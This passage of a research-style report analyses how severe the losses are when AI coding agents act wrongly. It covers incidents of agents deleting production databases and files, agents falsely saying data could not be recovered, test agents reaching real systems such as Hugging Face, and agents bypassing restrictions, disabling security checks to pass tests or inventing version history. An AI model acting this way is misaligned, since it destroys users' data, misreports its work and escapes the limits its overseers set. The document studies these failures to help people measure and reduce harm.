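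After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. A Railway employee confirmed the change in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a support thread started by sungkhum. With that window, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion the same afternoon, since Crane noticed it almost at once. A severity rating for volumeDelete would therefore have gone out of date within weeks, although the request itself had not changed.

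The new safeguard can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. Railway had emailed a link for restoring the data. A company whose agent deletes something on a Friday night has to read that email before Sunday night to restore the data in time.

### When the data was not really gone

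Like PocketOS, the customer in the 2025 Replit incident recovered data that had seemed lost. The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the deleted records.

The course site DataTalks.Club nearly lost its database for good in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to remove duplicate cloud resources. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a stored description. The description it used also covered the live site, so a single "terraform destroy" command removed the site's servers, database and automatic database snapshots. According to Grigorev, AWS support staff found a snapshot he could not see in his account and restored the database about a day after the deletion. He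 had to pay for a more expensive support plan.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. The Polish magazine PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the message Baude found when he returned, in which Claude admitted the mistake and told him the files could not be restored. In fact they could be, because Dropbox, the file storage service, still had them, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports.

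Baude posted the story himself but did not say which Claude model he was using or how it had access to his files, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether Claude misread the instruction or a tool did something unexpected. Cross draws the practical lesson that the recovery worked because Dropbox kept its version history where Claude could not reach it.

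An agent usually knows only about the recovery methods that its own tools offer. Claude may have been right that it could not restore Baude's files from where it was working, but Baude could restore them through Dropbox. Test graders should be careful with transcripts that end with the agent announcing a permanent loss. The loss will look irreversible to any person or model reading the transcript, but the Replit and Baude cases show that such an announcement can be false.

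In all these recoveries, a usable copy survived the agent's command. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends planning for this by keeping the recovery path outside the "failure domain", the set of things that one fault can take down together. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS had not done so, and were lucky that their providers kept copies they did not know about or could not see.

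### Partial and unknown losses

A developer lost part of a personal website in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in Russian. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands without asking.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of a database. It ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of that structure. To do the comparison, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it can empty and rebuild. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied that instead.

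The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from outdated instructions that left out the blog post and API key tables, so those two disappeared completely. The developer could restore most of the information from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild part of the site and refill the database. Antipov describes the project as personal and not critical, so the remaining losses did little harm.

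A grader who saw only the words "migrate diff" would probably have rated the command harmless, because the danger was in the address that followed. Software meant to block dangerous commands can miss the danger in the same way. According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, version 6.15 blocks its most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. A safeguard like that would have helped here only if it detected that a comparison command was about to empty a live database.

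The case with the most deleted files has the weakest evidence. In September 2026, a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Cross adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy.

The reported cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. An agent that deletes what seems to be part of the copy can then delete the original. The deletion also reportedly removed the local Git history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files. Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the account. If the project was also on a remote server, the developer may have lost only the work since the last upload; otherwise,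 the whole project could be lost.

### A deletion blamed on the wrong cause

The Swedish television season mentioned earlier has a clearer outcome. The lost material was the finished edit of *The Challenge*, due for release within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Early reports attributed the deletion to an AI agent, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error.

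The backup system had failed, so nobody could recover the edit. The raw footage survived, so the editors could recreate it, but cutting the entire season again was slow and expensive.

This case is useful evidence about severity, though not about how often agents delete things. Replacing months of lost editing takes much the same work whether a person or an agent deleted it. A company can therefore use human mistakes to help estimate the cost of an agent's, provided the missing data is the main source of the harm.

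### Equal levels with unequal losses

All the agent cases would rate L0 on Owiredu-Ashley's L0 to L6 scale as published, because none involved an attacker. The ratings in the table follow the scale's other rules without that restriction. The table leaves out the Swedish case.

| Case | What the agent deleted | What made recovery possible | Final loss, as far as known | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
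| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Production database records | Replit's rollback | Time, including a delay caused by the agent's false statement | L4 |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Live infrastructure, database and visible snapshots | A snapshot AWS staff found | About a day without the database, and a higher AWS bill | L4 |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database volume | Recovery by Railway | Days of disruption and emergency work, but apparently no data | L4 |
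| Supabase project, July 2026 | Contents of 22 live tables | Backups and other sources | Some data, and the work of rebuilding a personal site | L4 |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 (alleged) | Live project files | Unknown | Unknown | L3 if nothing could restore them |
| Baude, November 2026 | Lecture notes and syllabus | Dropbox | Probably little beyond the time spent restoring the files | L2 |

The four L4 cases ended very differently. PocketOS apparently lost no data permanently, while the Supabase developer lost some. Yet the PocketOS deletion almost certainly did more harm, because more people depended on the data. Several businesses needed it on a Saturday morning, with customers standing at the counter.

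Recovery time also depended on who had to carry out the recovery. Lemkin and Baude could use features already available to them, while Grigorev and Crane had to wait for staff at AWS and Railway. A scale that records only whether an action can be undone would treat these cases the same, although a rollback might take minutes and a recovery by the provider might take a weekend.

The scale gets the Baude case about right, since L2 is the lowest level in the table and the loss was small. But without Dropbox, Baude would have permanently lost a year of notes. Few people would consider that less serious than the Replit case, in which Lemkin got the deleted records back, yet Baude's loss would have been rated L3 and the Replit case is rated L4.

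### What recovery involves for the people doing it

The incidents in the table became news. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines less famous ones that users reported on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Yan collected 1,161 reports about three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI), made decisions on 106, and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail. In each episode, an agent's action or a change in its controls differed from what the user expected.

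To reduce hindsight bias, Yan rated the potential severity of each action before rating the damage that users documented. Thirteen of the 30 actions involved credentials, outside services, code sent to a shared repository, production systems or irreversible changes. Only five episodes ended in harm that Yan rated significant or critical. Another 12 caused material damage on the user's own machine, 10 caused minor damage or none, and the outcome of three is unknown.

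This is roughly what we would expect if safeguards often prevent potential harm from becoming actual harm. One Gemini CLI user had set up 14 rules forbidding dangerous commands, and the software listed all of them as active. The agent still deleted a branch of the user's code. The user got the branch back because it also existed on a remote server, but any work stored only on the local machine would have been lost.

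Other users had no such protection. Another Gemini CLI user wanted to see a list of old files before the agent deleted any, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A Claude Code agent that failed to move some folders deleted them instead, and the user lost five project directories. The agent had used the trash for a similar job earlier in the same session, so whether an agent's deletions can be undone can vary even within one session.

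Having a backup did not always help either. In one case, an agent's command put an invisible character into a text file. The user did not notice for several days, and by then the damaged file had reached the backups, so restoring it brought back the same damage. A company could pass every drill in which it deletes a table and restores it, and still be unprepared for a mistake like this, because the drill begins with a loss everyone knows about.

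None of the reports describe anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the user noticed only after the damage. Users then contained the problem fully in six episodes and partially in eight. In one episode, the agent stopped editing when the user typed "STOP", but then ran a command to reverse its edits without checking for unsaved work, which could have destroyed more than the original mistake.

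Recovery usually took substantial work in the reports that describe it. Yan rated the recovery burden low in one episode, moderate in 11, high in five and extreme in two. The other 11 reports do not describe it. Some of the effort went into finding out what had happened. After two restarts, a Codex user found that a recent conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a button marked "Continue". The user did not press it because doing so might have repeated work with real effects.

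People can therefore spend hours on recovery even if nothing is missing in the end. None of the severity scales in earlier sections would record those hours, and neither would a test that compares the final files with the originals.

Yan coded every episode alone, with an AI assistant proposing the codes, and did not run a planned consistency check. The sample overrepresents well-documented incidents, and several episodes share a technical cause. The examples convincingly show how recovery becomes difficult, but the proportions should not be used to predict what will happen at a particular company.

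### Tests that reached real systems

Several of these incidents began in environments that were supposed to be safe to change. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, a live database was treated as disposable in the Prisma case, and the developer whose files went missing had reportedly told the agent to work on a test copy. The agents damaged real data because the test environments were less isolated than their users believed.

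AI companies have had the same problem with their own tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed tests in which agents reached real systems outside the test environment. In one case, agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. A sandbox is meant to keep the realized loss at zero, but testers need evidence that it did.

When a test reaches an outside system, the usual severity rating is not enough. Testers can see from a log what the agent accessed or changed, but the affected organization has to work out which credentials to replace, which customers to notify and how much staff time the response took. Testers should record these actual losses separately from the potential severity of what the agent did inside the sandbox. The organization also had no chance to prepare for the test or decide whether to accept the risk.

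### What case reports leave out

None of the accounts of the six agent incidents gives a total for the loss in money. Crane describes the emergency work but does not estimate its cost, and the rental companies' losses are missing. The table is therefore enough to judge that the PocketOS deletion did more harm than the Supabase one, but not how much more.

The people reporting these incidents also have something at stake. Crane was angry with Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Railway had a strong interest in reassuring its other customers. Their agreement that the data came back is better evidence than either account alone. The Supabase case and the claim about 48,218 files each rest on one developer's post.

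Companies do not publicize every deletion, and the resulting bias is hard to correct. A company that restores a table in ten minutes has little reason to tell anyone. A company that loses its records permanently may keep quiet because it is embarrassed or expects to be sued. Unreported recoveries make recovery look less likely than it is, while unreported losses make it look more likely. Publicity might also change the outcome, if a provider makes an extra effort for a customer whose complaint thousands of people have read.

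Suppose agents delete a table at each of 100 companies. Ninety restore it within hours and six lose it for good, but none of these 96 reports what happened. The other four get their data back after a frightening weekend, and all four write about it. Someone who read only those four accounts would overestimate how long recovery usually takes and would not know that some companies never recovered their data.

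## Severity counted across deployed agents

Published accounts of lost data are too few and too unusual to show how severe agents' mistakes normally are, so researchers have also studied much larger collections of records. Some used logs, which record ordinary work as well as problems, and others used reports that people filed after something went wrong. The share that looks serious is below 0.1% or close to 60%, depending on the collection.

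### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes the largest collection, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to run agents on Claude models. Claude read each call with its context, such as the system prompt and the conversation so far, and scored its risk from 1 to 10, where 1 means that nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. The score is closer to potential severity than to risk, because its definition leaves out how likely the action is to go wrong.

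Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they did not.

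These shares are more reassuring about a typical call than about a whole task. An agent that makes 200 calls in one task would take 1.6 irreversible actions on average if its calls were typical, though many of those could be harmless emails. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. If mistakes on complex tasks tend to do more harm, the overall 73% overstates how often someone is involved when a mistake would be serious.

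Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and published average risk scores for some of them. Planting hidden code to steal API keys averaged 6.0, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6. A cluster averaging 3.6 could easily include a few deployments that would take down a hospital's website among thousands that would break a hobby page. Anthropic says the scores are useful for comparing actions but are not precise measurements. To protect privacy, its system drops clusters that come from too few customers, so unusual uses may be missing.

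Some of these calls may themselves come from tests, which is the hardest problem in using them to compare tests with deployment. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades in the sample went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. Its classifications do not separate production use from testing. A command that deletes a table in a disposable container can look the same as one that deletes a company's orders, so it may be impossible to tell from the log alone whether anyone lost anything.

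Removing every run labelled as a test would not fully solve this, because it could also discard actions taken on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

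The researchers also could not link API calls into sessions. If an agent deleted a file in one call and restored it in the next, the sample might contain only the deletion. Because they sampled calls rather than tasks, a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than an agent that finishes its work in three steps.

### When developers objected

Whole sessions show more of what happened after an agent acted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. The developers had saved the sessions with recording tools and made them public. The researchers looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer visibly objected or corrected it.

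GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes, then rejected nearly half in a second pass because the conversations didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

GPT-5.4 also rated how severe the harm was. In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust in the agent. In 8.44%, the agent damaged the code or another part of the system, but the developer could easily reverse the damage. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) were in the most severe class, damage that is permanent or takes substantial work to repair. In nearly all the remaining episodes, the log did not show the outcome.

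Harm rated "effort or trust only" can still be large. A developer who spends a weekend following an agent's wrong diagnosis has lost only effort if the agent changed nothing. In one episode, an agent gave a slide presentation the wrong shape, and the developer noticed in the next message. The mistake counts as system damage, so it is rated higher than the lost weekend. The scale mostly ranks harms by kind, so it would miss much of the recovery work that made the PocketOS deletion expensive.

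Of the 11 most severe episodes, five affected something outside the project, such as a cloud service, and four affected other parts of the project, such as its version history. Only 3% of the easily reversed damage reached outside systems. This fits the earlier recovery experiments, in which restoring an agent's own files did not recover data on other machines.

The severity ratings are not very reliable. Tang and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's labels for 100 episodes against labels that two people had agreed on after settling their differences. GPT-5.4 was right about damage severity 64% of the time, its lowest accuracy on the six things it labelled, and right about whether the log showed the problem being resolved 96% of the time. The two people had agreed on severity in 71% of the episodes before discussing them.

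An accuracy of 64% makes it hard to be very confident in the 90.50% figure. If GPT-5.4 called about 90 of those 100 episodes "effort or trust only", the same share as in the full collection, then at most ten of its 36 errors could be among the other ten episodes. The people must then have chosen a different level for at least 26 of the 90. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether they chose higher or lower levels, so the true share of damaging episodes could be well above or below the published one.

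The check provides even less evidence about the gravest class. That class makes up 0.07% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain none. The researchers also reran the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and report that the gravest class stayed below 2% with either model. That supports calling such episodes rare, but 2% of the full collection would be 322 episodes instead of 11.

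This study includes sessions in which little or nothing went wrong, so it gives a rough rate that cannot be calculated from incident reports alone. Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,870. The rate counts only damage that developers noticed and mentioned to the agent. A developer who found a missing file a week later, or restored it from a backup without telling the agent, might leave no trace in the log.

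The developers also prevented some of the harm. In 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a logged resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as people delegate longer tasks. There is already some sign of this. When command-line agents damaged something, the damage reached outside systems in 7.82% of cases, compared with 1.60% for agents built into a code editor. People tend to give command-line agents broader tasks, but the two groups also used different agents for different work, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

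### When users filed a report

A far larger share of failures looks serious in collections built from user complaints. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gathered 16,586 GitHub issues (users' fault reports) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them as safety failures that occurred during ordinary use, without an attacker.

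The researchers graded each incident on five levels, loosely modelled on CVSS:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair | Inventing a version history to hide errors |
| 3, medium | Damage that goes unnoticed at first | Disabling security code to get past failing tests |
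| 2, low | Code that becomes harder to maintain | Restructuring code without a good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | None given |

Of the 547 incidents, 150 were rated critical and 176 high, so 326 (60%) were in the top two levels. Data loss was reported in 170 incidents, and 48 involved financial loss.

These levels are also a poor guide to cost. Another of the critical examples is a developer whose agent set up an oversized database and other unnecessary cloud services, which the developer discovered six months later from a $2,400 bill. In the earlier illustration, deleting the orders table cost the company with tested backups more, $4,000, but the deletion would be rated high at most, not critical, because the company could restore the data. It is also hard to see why a bill that built up over six months counts as immediate harm.

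People seldom publicly report an agent's trivial mistakes, and the reviewers also removed ordinary bugs with no operational impact. Both filter out mild failures before anyone assigns a severity level. The same 326 incidents are only 2% of the 16,586 issues the researchers started with. Neither percentage measures how often an agent causes serious harm, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

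Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that severe failures are overrepresented in issue trackers and that their data can't give a failure rate per task. Yet they conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their evidence is that 65.1% of failures during bug fixing and 68.4% of those during setup or configuration were high or critical in severity, somewhat above the overall 60%. Agents with more power to change things plausibly do more damage, but to show this, the researchers would need to know how many bug-fixing and setup tasks agents completed without trouble.

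### When an event reached a public registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on a wider range of sources, including security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, news and court records. It contains 487 records, and its main analysis covers the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning a real person or organization suffered a consequence.

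That 24% depends mostly on how the events came to light:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| A failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A vulnerability that someone reported | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Among attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, 78 of 94 records (83%) involved realized harm. Among reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, 3 of 242 (about 1%) did. If security researchers published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations next year, the share of all records involving realized harm would fall sharply even if agents did as much damage as before.

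The share of records with realized harm depends on which sources are included. It rises from 24% to 31% without the records that came first from one prolific website run by a security researcher, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The registry's compilers present these figures as a description of their collection, not as an estimate of risk.

A similar problem affects the registry's figures for autonomy. Realized harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those about assistants, most of which are reported vulnerabilities or demonstrations. Among failures without an attacker, all four assistant records involved realized harm, compared with 13 of 16 for fully autonomous systems. These samples are too small to show which type does more harm, but the overall gap is clearly due largely to the mix of sources, so it is not good evidence that autonomy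 is dangerous.

The registry records whether harm occurred but not how much. Its compilers found too little information about reversibility and financial loss to analyse either. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, and so does a single user's lost folder. The compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

### The four results side by side

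| Study | What counts as one | Source | Scale | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A tool call | Random sample of its API traffic | Risk from 1 to 10, plus whether the action seems reversible | 998,481 calls, possibly including tests | 0.8% apparently irreversible |
| Tang and colleagues | An episode in which a developer objected | Coding sessions that developers made public | From no damage to damage that is hard to reverse | 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions | 0.07% hard to reverse |
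| Al Hasan and Biswas | A confirmed safety failure | Issues on GitHub | Five levels, negligible to critical | 547 incidents | 60% high or critical |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | A publicly disclosed event | Advisories, research, news and other public records | Realized harm or none | 336 records | 24% with realized harm |

The percentages measure different things. Suppose an agent deletes the orders table at the company with tested backups, and an administrator restores it within two hours. In the API sample, the deletion would be a single call, which Claude might consider irreversible unless the conversation mentioned the backups. In the coding sessions, it would count only if the developer objected, and GPT-5.4 would then have to decide whether the administrator's work was an easy repair. On GitHub, it would probably be rated high, if anyone reported it. In the registry, it would count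 as realized harm whether or not the orders were restored.

The denominators also differ in how much ordinary work they include. Most of the API calls did nothing wrong. The session study excludes such uneventful actions and divides by the episodes that annoyed a developer, while the GitHub study divides by confirmed safety failures. The same agent behaviour would therefore produce a higher "serious" share in the session study than in the API calls, and a higher share still in the GitHub study.

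### How selective reporting changes severity

Suppose agents make 10,000 mistakes, of which 100 are severe. If people report half of the severe mistakes and 1% of the others, an archive of those reports will contain 50 severe mistakes and 99 milder ones. Severe mistakes then make up 34% of the archive but only 1% of all mistakes, even if every report is accurate.

The distortion follows a simple rule:

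Reported odds of severe harm = true odds × (chance of reporting a severe mistake ÷ chance of reporting a milder one)

In the GitHub study, 326 of the 547 reported failures (60%) were in the top two severity levels. If users were ten times as likely to report these failures as milder ones, the true share in those levels would be about 13%. If they were a hundred times as likely, it would be about 1.5%. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for agents, so severe failures could be either fairly common or rare.

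Without an assumption about the ratio, the reports tell us very little about the true share of failures that are severe. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) discusses bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which show how far missing cases could move a result. If nine in ten failures never reached GitHub, the severe failures reported there would be 6% of all failures. The missing failures could all be mild or all be severe, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

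Another problem with counting incidents is that the count rises when more people use agents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the number of reports into how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per use. Their method begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. For the database agent, the question might be how many companies that let an agent change a production database permanently lose data each year. An analyst would then have to estimate both the number of such companies and the number of losses. Under this method, the analyst should not give an estimate if the plausible range for either number spans more than a factor of 100.

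Mengesha and colleagues show how unstable raw counts can be, using incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. The number of records rose sixfold, but the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold because a few of the new records summarized the experiences of many people.

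They prefer to compare trends, because a constant reporting bias largely cancels out. If people report 5% of permanent losses every year, twice as many reports means twice as many losses. This would help a company learn whether agents are becoming more dangerous per use. Comparing trends doesn't correct the severity shares, because people could report severe losses much more readily than minor ones every year.

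### Why none of them is the severity distribution

A severity distribution for deployed agents would show what share of all their harmful actions caused each level of loss. Anthropic sampled real traffic but did not measure losses. The session study covers real damage, but only damage that developers mentioned before the conversation ended. The GitHub posts and registry records often describe damage in more detail, but people chose which events to make public.

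All four also give a narrow view of where agents work. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, and the session and GitHub studies cover nothing else. Programmers can recover from mistakes unusually easily because version control keeps old copies of their code. An agent that pays suppliers or changes patients' records might make fewer but more harmful mistakes. Claude is also heavily represented, since it is the only model in the API sample and Claude Code is prominent in both coding studies.

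Of the four, the session study is probably the best guide to everyday coding, because it includes uneventful sessions and follows the conversation after a mistake. The GitHub study and the registry are more useful for identifying the kinds of serious harm agents can cause. None of the four provides a reliable average loss for a company's own cost calculation.

### Whether a test rating predicts a later loss

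None of the four studies links a severity rating from a test to the later loss from the same kind of action, and no other published study seems to have done so. This is partly because most tests produce no severity rating to compare with a loss. Li and colleagues classified 40 benchmarks for agent behaviour and found that 34 used sandboxes, but few weighted their results by severity.

Researchers have instead compared tests with one another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang and Han, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent runs are safe. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some extent. The strongest correlation, 0.72, was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models give in to harmful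 requests. Both measure much the same thing, so the correlation is evidence that they measure it consistently, but it does not show that a model with a worse score causes larger losses once deployed.

There is at least a way to connect how often failures occur in tests with how often they occur in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that request is in practice, much as the earlier formula for expected loss weights contexts. As noted earlier, Williams and colleagues checked forecasts of frequency against later conversations. But the proposal does not extend to severity, because twice as many failures may cause far more than twice the harm.

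The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that benchmarks in general do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, so understanding a system's risk requires studying how people use it and what happens as a result.

A direct study would need data from companies that use agents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. Measuring the two separately requires either tests with known error rates or logs that include failures someone caught in time. The paper recommends working with companies' private audit data instead of relying on public incident databases. To study deletions, testers could fix their severity ratings in advance. Participating companies would then log every wrongful deletion their agents attempted and, a few weeks later, record what they had restored, how many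 hours it took and what they had lost.

For such a study, the companies would need to follow about 56,000 sessions to expect 30 hard-to-reverse episodes, at a rate of one in 1,870 sessions. They could reach 30 sooner by concentrating on agents with access to production systems, but would then need to weight the results to match how often agents have that access in ordinary use.
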